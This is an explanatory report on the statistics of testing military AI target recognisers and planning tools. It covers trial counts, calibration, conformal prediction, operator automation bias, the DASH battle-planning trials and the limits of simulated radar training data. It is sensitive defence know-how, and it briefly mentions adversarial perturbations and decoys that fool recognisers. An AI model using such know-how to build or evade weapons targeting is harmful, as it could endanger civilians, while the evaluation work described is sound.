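When only 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, about 15% of the example system's alerts are right. Rare targets also increase the number of trials needed. A random sample of passing traffic would need about 2,900 vehicles to include 29 targets, and over 10,000 to include 103. Adding extra targets to the test set avoids this, but testers still need enough other vehicles to measure false alarms. If 59 of these produce no alerts, the test can show only that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, so the army could count on no more than about 15% of alerts being right. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate must be at most 0.9%, and showing that takes 332 vehicles with no alerts. If only 1 vehicle in 1,000 were a target, showing that half the alerts are right would take about 3,300.

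Splitting the results by condition multiplies the number of trials needed again. Requiring 29 successes in each of the envelope's 144 combinations of conditions would take 4,176 vehicle passes. The contract requires only a recall of at least 80% against each of four backgrounds. Fourteen successes in a row support 80%, so four such tests would take 56 vehicles, but a recogniser with 95% recall everywhere would pass all four without a miss only 6% of the time. With 200 vehicles, 50 per background, and up to five misses allowed in each test, the same recogniser would pass all four about 86% of the time.

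The army should still pay for this, at least in the conditions where it most expects targets, because an overall score can hide a weakness in one of them. DOT&E similarly warns against pooling and averaging data from different tests. Testers should also choose the conditions beforehand. If they search 144 small groups of results afterwards, some will look bad by chance, and they will need fresh images to tell which weaknesses are real.

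### Reused test sets and adaptive enemies

A 5% risk applies to a single attempt. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of the recogniser, each with a true recall of exactly 90%, and their misses are unrelated. The chance that at least one finds all 29 vehicles is 38%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the limit for each version would be 0.5%, and each would have to find 51 vehicles in a row.

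This correction requires many more trials when testers compare many systems, since ten systems make 45 pairs. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several robot control policies with a method that needs fewer trials because it shifts the permitted risk between comparisons as results come in.

Neither method solves the problem of feedback. A developer who keeps the changes that raise the score gradually fits the recogniser to that test set, even without learning which images caused the failures. The score then rises faster than performance in the field. Reporting only a pass or a fail reveals less, but using fresh images for each attempt is safer.

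The calculations assume that the vehicles in the test represent those the drone will meet later, but an enemy can make sure they don't. If the enemy moves every vehicle to the woodland edge, where the recogniser in the earlier example found only 62%, the recogniser's overall recall falls to 62%, however many thousands of vehicles the testers used. More trials reduce uncertainty only about the conditions sampled, and the enemy can choose others. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which attackers cause misclassification with very small, carefully chosen changes to an input. A random sample of ordinary scenes would almost never contain such changes. Against an adaptive enemy, worst-case results and deception trials are more useful to the army than a larger sample.

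### Failure rates too low to test

A 90% recall is a modest target. Suppose instead that the army armed the drone and allowed it to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target at most once in a million encounters. Under the zero-failure rule, the drone would have to complete about three million encounters without a mistake.

In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone can't demonstrate the reliability some safety-critical software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

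Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs, and extrapolate. Using data from an experiment with six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The second is to run three separately written versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the combined system is extremely reliable. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model also tended to fail together.

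Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion through probability. If an observer has no earlier evidence and sees a system run for time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000, so an even chance of a billion more hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

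They also found diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After the system's 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. A computer can run stored images through a recogniser about that fast, but the images must be distinct, realistic and correctly labelled, and millions of real ones rarely exist. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation now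 allows very long tests, but noted that this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers are correct. They also said they had not set a universal numerical limit, because the feasible claim depends on the system and the evidence available.

A buyer who can't show that a system meets an extreme requirement could openly accept a lower one or decline to field the system. Another option is to design the larger system so that it doesn't depend on extreme reliability from one component. Littlewood and Strigini described British nuclear guidelines that took this approach by ruling out any assumption that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. For an armed drone, a separate check before firing could serve a similar purpose if it doesn't share the recogniser's weaknesses.

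### Evidence from before the test

An army usually has some evidence about a system before the acceptance test, such as developmental test results or experience with a similar recogniser. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The assessor expresses it as a prior, a set of probabilities for how good the system might be, and updates the prior with the acceptance test results.

A Bayesian test barely reduces the number of trials when there is no useful prior evidence. If the assessor initially treats every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the recogniser must find 28 vehicles in a row, instead of 29, to have a 95% probability of exceeding 90% recall. A strong prior can reduce the testing needed much more. In DOT&E's vehicle example, a Bayesian test allowing one failure takes 2,940 miles instead of 7,780, and has a producer's risk of 5% instead of 58%.

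The danger is that optimistic assumptions do the work of the missing tests. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this by asking the assessor for only the beliefs the evidence supports, and then calculating the result under the least favourable prior that fits them. For example, an assessor might be able to justify a probability *q* that the recogniser's miss rate is at most 2%, and nothing more. In the worst case, a good recogniser misses exactly 2% and a bad one misses barely more than the permitted 10%, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. After *n* vehicles without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is within 10% is then at least

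*q* × 0.98ⁿ / [*q* × 0.98ⁿ + (1 − *q*) × 0.90ⁿ].

Reaching 95% takes 9 vehicles if *q* is 90% and 25 if *q* is 70%. If *q* is 50%, it takes 35, which is more than the ordinary zero-failure test requires. The case for a shorter test therefore depends on whether the assessor can defend a *q* of 90% rather than 70%.

A single failure can undo the saving in trials. Salako and Muhammad modelled a safety monitor for self-driving cars that fails once after a long clean run. If the assessor knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, but has only a lower limit on the total failure rate, worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of later success restores it. This happens because the assessor hasn't ruled out that a good monitor would never make that kind of error, so under the worst prior the failure proves that the monitor is bad. Confidence can recover if the assessor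 has a separate lower limit for each kind of failure. If the log records only that something failed, the calculation can give more confidence than the full record would justify. Test logs should therefore record false alarms and misses separately.

The prior evidence also has to apply to the system under test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that reliability tests must use the same software version, which limits the use of results from before an update. DOT&E wants test plans to specify in advance when outside data are acceptable, how testers will score failures, and how they will combine results, which is especially important when some of the trials are simulated. A developer's good record is useful but limited evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that a developer's ten past projects all succeeded should give the next one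 only a 92% chance of success.

Strong priors are especially hard to justify for learned components. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found that prior knowledge could substantially help the case for a self-driving car if its design gave good reason to expect safety before road testing. With conventional software, that reason might come from inspecting the code or proving that it meets its specification. But machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining such assurance, which makes operational testing more important, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) observes. The Bayesian approach therefore tends to reduce testing least for the systems that depend on testing most. It can still be worthwhile for a component like the drone's recogniser, where the requirement is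 moderate and the army may have relevant results from earlier trials of the same version.

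## Calibrating the system's confidence and the operator's reliance

An acceptance test can show that the drone's recogniser finds enough air-defence vehicles without showing whether the "95%" displayed beside a particular alert can be trusted. Testers need to check that number separately, because an officer might use it to decide whether to send a second drone for a closer look. They also need to check how operators use the number, because even an accurate one is of little use to someone who accepts or rejects every alert.

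### Measuring calibration

Written as a formula, confidence calibration means that, for every confidence *p* between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

No test produces enough alerts at any one exact confidence to check this, so testers sort them into bins of similar confidence. Suppose a test set rich in air-defence vehicles produces 1,000 alerts, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Alerts | Share correct | Gap |
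|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 85% | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 300 | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 200 | 50% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated recogniser's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the recogniser is overconfident. The diagram shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, but unless it also shows the number of alerts in each bin, a point based on five alerts looks as reliable as one based on 500.

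The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the alerts:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |share correct in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of alerts in the bin and *N* is the total. For the drone this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075.

An average like this can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose 400 of the alerts at 0.95 came from open ground, where 95% were right, and 100 came from woodland edges, where 45% were right. Together they are 85% right, so the table would look the same, although the confidence is accurate on open ground and far too high at woodland edges. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors at rare confidence levels also have little effect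 on the ECE. Ten alerts at 0.99 that all proved wrong would add only 0.01 to the ECE of a set of 1,000.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct alert and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

A lower Brier score is better, and a developer gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The drone's alerts score 0.183. A program that gave every alert a confidence of 0.735, the share of all alerts that were correct, would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.195.

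The Brier score mixes calibration with the difficulty of the task. Only 0.006 of the recogniser's 0.183 comes from miscalibration. The rest arises because the recogniser can't separate right alerts from wrong ones more sharply, so a poor score doesn't show which problem to fix. Some versions add up the squared differences for every possible answer, which doubles the score when there are two answers, so a contract that sets a limit on the score has to specify the version.

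Developers often skip these measurements. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers on AI models for satellite and aerial images and found that none reported a measure of confidence calibration. Where the term "calibration" appeared, it referred to the sensor. Calibrating the sensor well doesn't make the model's confidence reliable. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an infrared detector that used true temperature differences was slightly better at finding people than one that used matching greyscale values. But its confidence was less reliable, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when the researchers scrambled the temperature readings or removed their absolute scale.

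### Correcting the confidence with one number

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which has nothing to do with heat. The recogniser computes a raw score *z* for each vehicle and converts it to a probability. Temperature scaling divides the score by a number *T* first:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes each one towards 0 or 1. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the correct answers in a calibration set. A network with many possible answers divides all its raw scores by the same *T*.

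Suppose this gives *T* = 1.7 for the drone. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by 1.7 gives 1.73, which converts back to a confidence of 0.85, the share of those alerts that were right. The other two levels fall to about 0.66 and 0.53. The ECE drops from 0.075 to about 0.02. The middle bin is now slightly underconfident, because a single value of *T* can't close gaps of different sizes.

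The remaining 0.02 may be due to chance. In tests of 1,000 alerts, even a perfectly calibrated recogniser with these confidence levels would have an average ECE of about 0.019, because the share correct in each bin varies from test to test. A buyer who wanted an ECE below 0.01 would need roughly four times as many alerts just to bring this noise below that level. As with recall, 100 frames of one vehicle don't count as 100 separate alerts.

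Temperature scaling leaves the ranking of vehicles unchanged, so it can't help the recogniser find a vehicle under netting, but it can change which alerts the operator sees. Suppose the drone logs every alert but interrupts the operator only when confidence is above 0.70. After scaling, the 300 alerts at 0.75 drop to 0.66 and no longer interrupt the operator, although 210 of them are right. The army could keep them by lowering the cut-off to 0.62.

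Temperature scaling works well on familiar data for such a simple method. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, and from 0.038 to 0.021 for an older Vision Transformer. The newer designs were underconfident, so the correction had to raise their confidence.

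The calibration set needs good labels as well as suitable images. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted *T* to single "correct" labels and then scored the result against the full spread of human opinion. Fitting *T* to that spread directly would have improved the Brier score by at most 0.003 on everyday photographs, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on language questions where people often disagreed. A vehicle does have a true type, which a log kept on the ground can establish. But if the army relies on analysts instead, and six out of ten call a blurred shape an air-defence vehicle, a majority label will treat that identification as certain when the image doesn't justify it.

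### From confidence to an alert

Calibrated confidence lets the army derive an alert threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let a miss cost *M* and a false alarm cost *F*. If a vehicle has probability *p* of being a target, staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*, and raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The alert is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

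For a surveillance flight, a miss might be nine times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.10. If an alert would send a patrol into danger, a false alarm might be nine times as bad as a miss, and the threshold would be 0.90.

Overconfidence makes this calculation go wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, an officer would act on all 500 alerts with a stated confidence of 0.95, although only 85% are right. If a miss is a loss of one unit and a false alarm a loss of nine, acting on the 75 wrong alerts loses 675 units, while ignoring all 500 would have lost 425.

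The formula is hard to use. There is no agreement on how much weight to give a wrongly attacked lorry, and the law of armed conflict limits attacks whatever the cost ratio. The formula also treats each alert separately, although an operator who spends 30 seconds on one has less time for the next. The army may want different thresholds for different missions. Each threshold gives a different recall and false-alarm rate, so the acceptance test has to cover every threshold the army intends to use.

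### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Testers start with *n* vehicles of known type. They score each one as 1 minus the probability the recogniser gave to the correct answer, so worse mistakes get higher scores. They choose an error rate *a*, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take as the cut-off the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up. For a new vehicle, they score each possible answer as 1 minus its probability, and the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

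With 199 vehicles and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 180th score. If that score is 0.62, the set includes any answer with a probability of at least 0.38. A vehicle with a 0.90 probability of being an air-defence vehicle gets that answer alone. One with a probability of 0.55 gets both "air-defence" and "other", so the operator knows to look again.

The guarantee, called coverage, is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − *a*.

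It follows from counting. If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The score falls within the cut-off in 180 of them, or 90%. The argument doesn't require the network's confidence to be calibrated, but a poor network produces more sets with several answers, which are less useful.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the testers might have drawn, so with one particular set of 199 the true coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%. It is also an average over all vehicles, so, like accuracy, it can be high even if the method fails on every rare air-defence vehicle. Testers can fix this second problem by calculating a separate cut-off from air-defence vehicles alone, though they then need at least 99 of them for a useful 99% guarantee.

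The counting argument also assumes that the calibration and field examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined examples is equally likely. Randomly dividing the vehicles from one exercise into two groups satisfies this assumption, but calibrating in one country and flying in another generally doesn't. If coverage differed between open ground and woodland as recall did in the earlier example, coverage would fall from 90% to 62% once the enemy moved every vehicle to the woodland edge.

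### When field conditions change

The easiest shift to handle is a change in how common targets are. If each type of vehicle still looks the same, testers can convert a confidence to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply by the ratio of the odds of a target in the field to those in the calibration set, and convert back. Suppose the calibration set had equal numbers of air-defence and other vehicles, but the field has 100 others for every air-defence vehicle. The multiplier is 0.01, so a calibrated 0.85 becomes about 0.05. An alert would need a confidence of 0.99 before correction to have an even chance of being right. The army can make this correction only if it has a fair idea of the new mix, and in wartime it may have sent the drone to learn that mix.

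A change in the images themselves is harder to correct for. Temperature scaling uses the calibration set to determine how much confidence to assign to a given raw score. If fog makes the network less accurate but its raw scores stay high, the reported confidence also stays high, because *T* does not change.

In August 2026 Lehmann and colleagues showed that temperature scaling fitted on clear satellite and aerial images can fail when the images contain cloud. They took 16 image models, mostly pretrained, trained a simple classifier on the output of each, and fitted *T* on 400 clear images per dataset. Then they added simulated cloud at five levels of severity. By the third level, average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%. At that level, temperature scaling slightly increased the ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose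 models.

A common safeguard is to send the least confident answers to a person. In the same experiments, the accuracy gained by setting aside the least confident tenth of answers shrank to almost nothing as the cloud thickened, because many wrong answers came with high confidence. The ranking of the models on clear images also barely predicted which would be best calibrated under cloud. The clouds were artificial, and the researchers didn't retrain the full models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a military system. A buyer should still be wary of a calibration figure measured only on clear images.

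Temperature scaling sometimes makes calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and blur, to the ImageNet photographs. For a classifier called EVA, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth, probably because EVA started out underconfident. For example, if a classifier gives 0.80 confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, temperature scaling raises the 0.80 to 0.90. If fog then cuts accuracy to 75% without changing the classifier's confidence, the unscaled figure is 5 points too high and the scaled one is 15 points too high.

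Initial underconfidence doesn't reliably protect calibration, though. When Hekler and colleagues adapted newer designs to skin images, calibration again got worse as the images degraded. They attribute the earlier robustness to extensive pretraining on similar pictures. Military sensor images probably resemble the medical case more closely, since they are specialised and relatively scarce.

The best-known military example is an experimental target recogniser that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described to Defense One in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent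 of the time" while its confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

This is an official's spoken account with no published test behind it, so the number of images and how the Air Force measured confidence are unknown. Air Force Times later wrote that the 25% came from "real conditions", but Simpson described only a change of sensor and angle. For a recogniser that chooses between two answers, no value of *T* could have closed the gap between confidence and accuracy, because even an infinitely large *T* would only lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.50.

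Some newer methods cope better without needing examples from the new conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues let *T* depend on how a confidence ranks among those in the calibration set. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction for a self-driving car's detector also depend on how closely an object's internal representation matches those of correctly detected objects in training, so that unfamiliar objects get lower confidence. Isotonic regression, an older alternative to temperature scaling, replaces the single number with a rising step function that maps each confidence to the share of predictions correct at that level. The table gives the calibration error after each correction, fitted on familiar data and tested under shift.

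| Test | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, most severe corruption (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 33.0% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 9.9% |
| Driving cameras, corrupted images (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | 13.0% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Driving cameras, calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | 10.1% | 8.5% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

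The gains are uneven. On corrupted driving images, the new method barely improves on isotonic regression. On everyday images, the 9.9% is still more than four times the same method's 2.3% on clean ones. Each method also depends on an assumption that an enemy could make false. Ranking helps only if the disturbance keeps the confidences in roughly the same order, and a decoy built to resemble the training images would probably not register as unfamiliar.

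Lehmann and colleagues tried another remedy, replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images. For the drone, the practical course is to measure calibration separately in each part of the operating envelope and to withhold the confidence percentage from the operator where calibration fails.

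### How far operators rely on the system

Researchers measure reliance by showing people outputs already known to be right or wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose an operator reviews 100 alerts, 70 of them right, and accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Her under-reliance is 10% and her over-reliance is 40%. She makes 81 correct decisions, compared with 70 if she had accepted everything. Testers need both rates, because an operator who rejects every alert has no over-reliance.

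These rates leave out the vehicles the recogniser misses. An operator who would have spotted a vehicle unaided may stop searching once a machine is doing it. Testers can detect this by giving some crews the same video without the recogniser. Questionnaires about trust are cheaper, but they record how operators feel about a system, not whether operators catch its mistakes.

Controlled experiments have found both kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer missed roughly two in five of the events it failed to point out, while people without it missed almost none of them. Some also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always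 correct. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used a task closer to the drone operator's. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted, so an explanation can replace under-reliance with over-reliance.

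Knowledge of AI also affects how much people rely on it, but unevenly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared different people and didn't test a training course, but it gives an army some reason to check whether a short course leaves operators overconfident in the machine.

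In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people the AI's confidence led them to follow it more when confidence was high and less when it was low. The joint decisions of the people and the AI didn't become more accurate, apparently because the people had little information that the AI lacked. A drone operator can improve the joint decision only if she has information the AI lacks, such as a second camera or a report from the ground.

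Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Professionals also reject automation. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in earlier US military trials who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. One case isn't enough to judge how common this is.

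The right level of reliance also changes with conditions. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven, a US targeting and intelligence platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. An analyst who had learned in clear weather how much to trust Maven would trust it far too much in bad weather.

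The zero-failure rule also applies to reliance. To show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of wrong outputs, the crews must catch 29 wrong outputs in a row, preferably with the catches spread across many people. If 1 output in 20 is wrong, the test needs about 580 outputs. Planting extra errors would shorten the test, but crews would learn to expect errors and become more watchful than they would be in service.

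### The DASH planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for battle planning in three trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, held in the summer, software teams had two weeks to build tools that matched targets with suitable aircraft and weapons. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the AI produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the AI was about 400 times as fast.

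Claude added that some of the AI's plans weren't completely workable. The errors were subtle. In one example he gave The War Zone, a plan used an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. A planner could easily overlook this if the aircraft, range and timing all looked right.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) sounds more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true, since human planners make mistakes too. The department also mentioned one case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A crew using the unchanged version would have had to identify the 30% that were invalid.

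Fast planning tools also shift officers' work from writing plans to checking them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, checking one company's output would take more than 100 hours. In practice, the crew would look at only the few solutions the software ranked highest, so the ranking would need its own test.

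The third trial took place in the autumn. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. The project's director, Col. John Ohlund, said his team saw no hallucinations, the invented answers that language models sometimes give.

The comparison is weaker evidence about experienced planners than it seems. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most were trained in air operations but had to plan across several domains, and they worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. People and machines received the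 same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its software could use.

The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, and picking the best one after the event tends to overstate its performance. The simulation didn't fully include weather, the source of Claude's example from the previous trial, and people announced weather effects such as an airfield closure manually. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

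There is less evidence on reliance. Henley reports that operators' trust rose during the trial. One lieutenant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", and that they increased her trust by giving her a good starting point. Using the outputs this way may be sensible, but rising trust is a good sign only if crews still reject bad plans. A test of reliance would give crews, without warning, some plans with errors like the infrared weapon under cloud and count how many they approved.

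*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a 2026 follow-up experiment. In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described a trial in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The trial's research lead said the workload data supported the view that air and space operators face similar decision problems, and that a well-designed tool can free up their attention. Lower workload is useful, but it could also mean that people are checking less.

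In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested keeping early uses of AI narrow so that operators can still sense roughly what the answer should look like and notice when it is wrong. This favours tools that match one weapon to one target over tools that plan a whole operation, at least until crews have shown they can catch the errors in larger plans.

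## Training on simulated sensor data

Real images of enemy equipment are scarce, especially radar images. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes measuring a foreign tank or aircraft by radar as nearly impossible. An army can't send an aircraft to circle an enemy battery, or start a forest fire to see how a vehicle looks through smoke.

Trials would be expensive even with a captured vehicle, because its radar image changes with its heading, the ground beneath it, the direction of its turret, and details such as an open door or an attached fuel tank. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated ten vehicles at every half-degree of heading and three downward radar angles, which produced 21,600 images. Repeating these with 30 ground surfaces produced 648,000. The simulator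 needed less than four hours on one graphics card.

### From a 3D model to a labelled image

A simulator builds an image in steps, and each step leaves something out.

The developer starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, a mesh of flat polygons. Few developers have an enemy manufacturer's drawings, so they work from photographs or download a ready-made model, and the shape is only roughly right. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) checked some downloaded models against photographs and a manual. The bulldozer was 25 cm too wide and 30 cm too long, and a truck had no rear bumper or winch. The developer then gives each surface a material, usually a generic one, which can be wrong. In one of the downloaded models, the log on the vehicle's back was modeled as metal.

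The next step is to add a scene. For camera images, researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the defence ministry, place the vehicle against a panoramic photograph. The vehicle leaves no tracks in the photograph, and no branches hang over the vehicle. Radar developers often use a flat or randomly bumpy surface without trees or buildings.

The program then computes how light or radio waves travel through the scene. An exact solution for radio waves takes too long when generating thousands of images, so fast simulators treat the waves as rays and follow them for a few bounces. This method leaves out some effects, such as waves bending around edges.

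The last step simulates the sensor. A real imaging radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses as it flies past. Fast simulators compute a single view from the middle of the flight path, blur it to the radar's resolution and add noise. They leave out changes that build up along the path, such as a shifting shadow.

The program adds the label automatically, but labelling an image "T-72" doesn't make the model resemble a real T-72 tank.

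Together, these omissions make up the sim-to-real gap. Liu and David (2026) point out in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulated data are also unusually clean, and that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real conditions.

### Radar recognition and its test data

Radar gives the clearest evidence on this gap, because researchers have tested many methods on the same real measurements. A longer antenna produces a sharper radar image, but an aircraft can't carry one long enough to show a distant tank in detail. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead sends pulses from a small antenna as the aircraft moves, and combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. It works at night and through cloud.

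In a SAR image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points next to a dark shadow. The bright points are where surfaces and corners reflect the radar waves straight back. The speckled background is called clutter. A small change in the vehicle's shape can noticeably change the bright points, so an error of a few centimetres in a 3D model can matter more in a simulated SAR image than in a simulated photograph.

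Most researchers test on MSTAR, a collection of real SAR images that two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. The usual test covers ten types of vehicle, including tanks, trucks and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar angled down at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The test is easier than it sounds because both sets show the same 14 vehicles, at almost the same headings and in the same places. A network could therefore recognise a vehicle partly by the bushes around it.

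The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study simulation. It pairs about 1,300 real images with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. Its makers used notes and photographs from the original measurements to match each 3D model to the actual vehicle. They also shifted each real image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which nobody could do in the field without already knowing what the image showed.

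### When the simulated vehicles stopped matching

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and reached accuracies above 90% on its real ones. In 2022, Camus and colleagues tested how much of this success depended on the close match between the simulated and real images. They undid the alignment between the two sets and added real images of T-72s and BMP-2s (infantry fighting vehicles) whose equipment differed from that of the simulated ones. The accuracy of the method that had scored 91% fell to 48%, and no other method exceeded 49%.

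They then simulated the ten MSTAR types from their downloaded models with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry, and tested on the real MSTAR images. The method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. All the training runs had converged normally, so a developer would have seen no sign of the problem during training.

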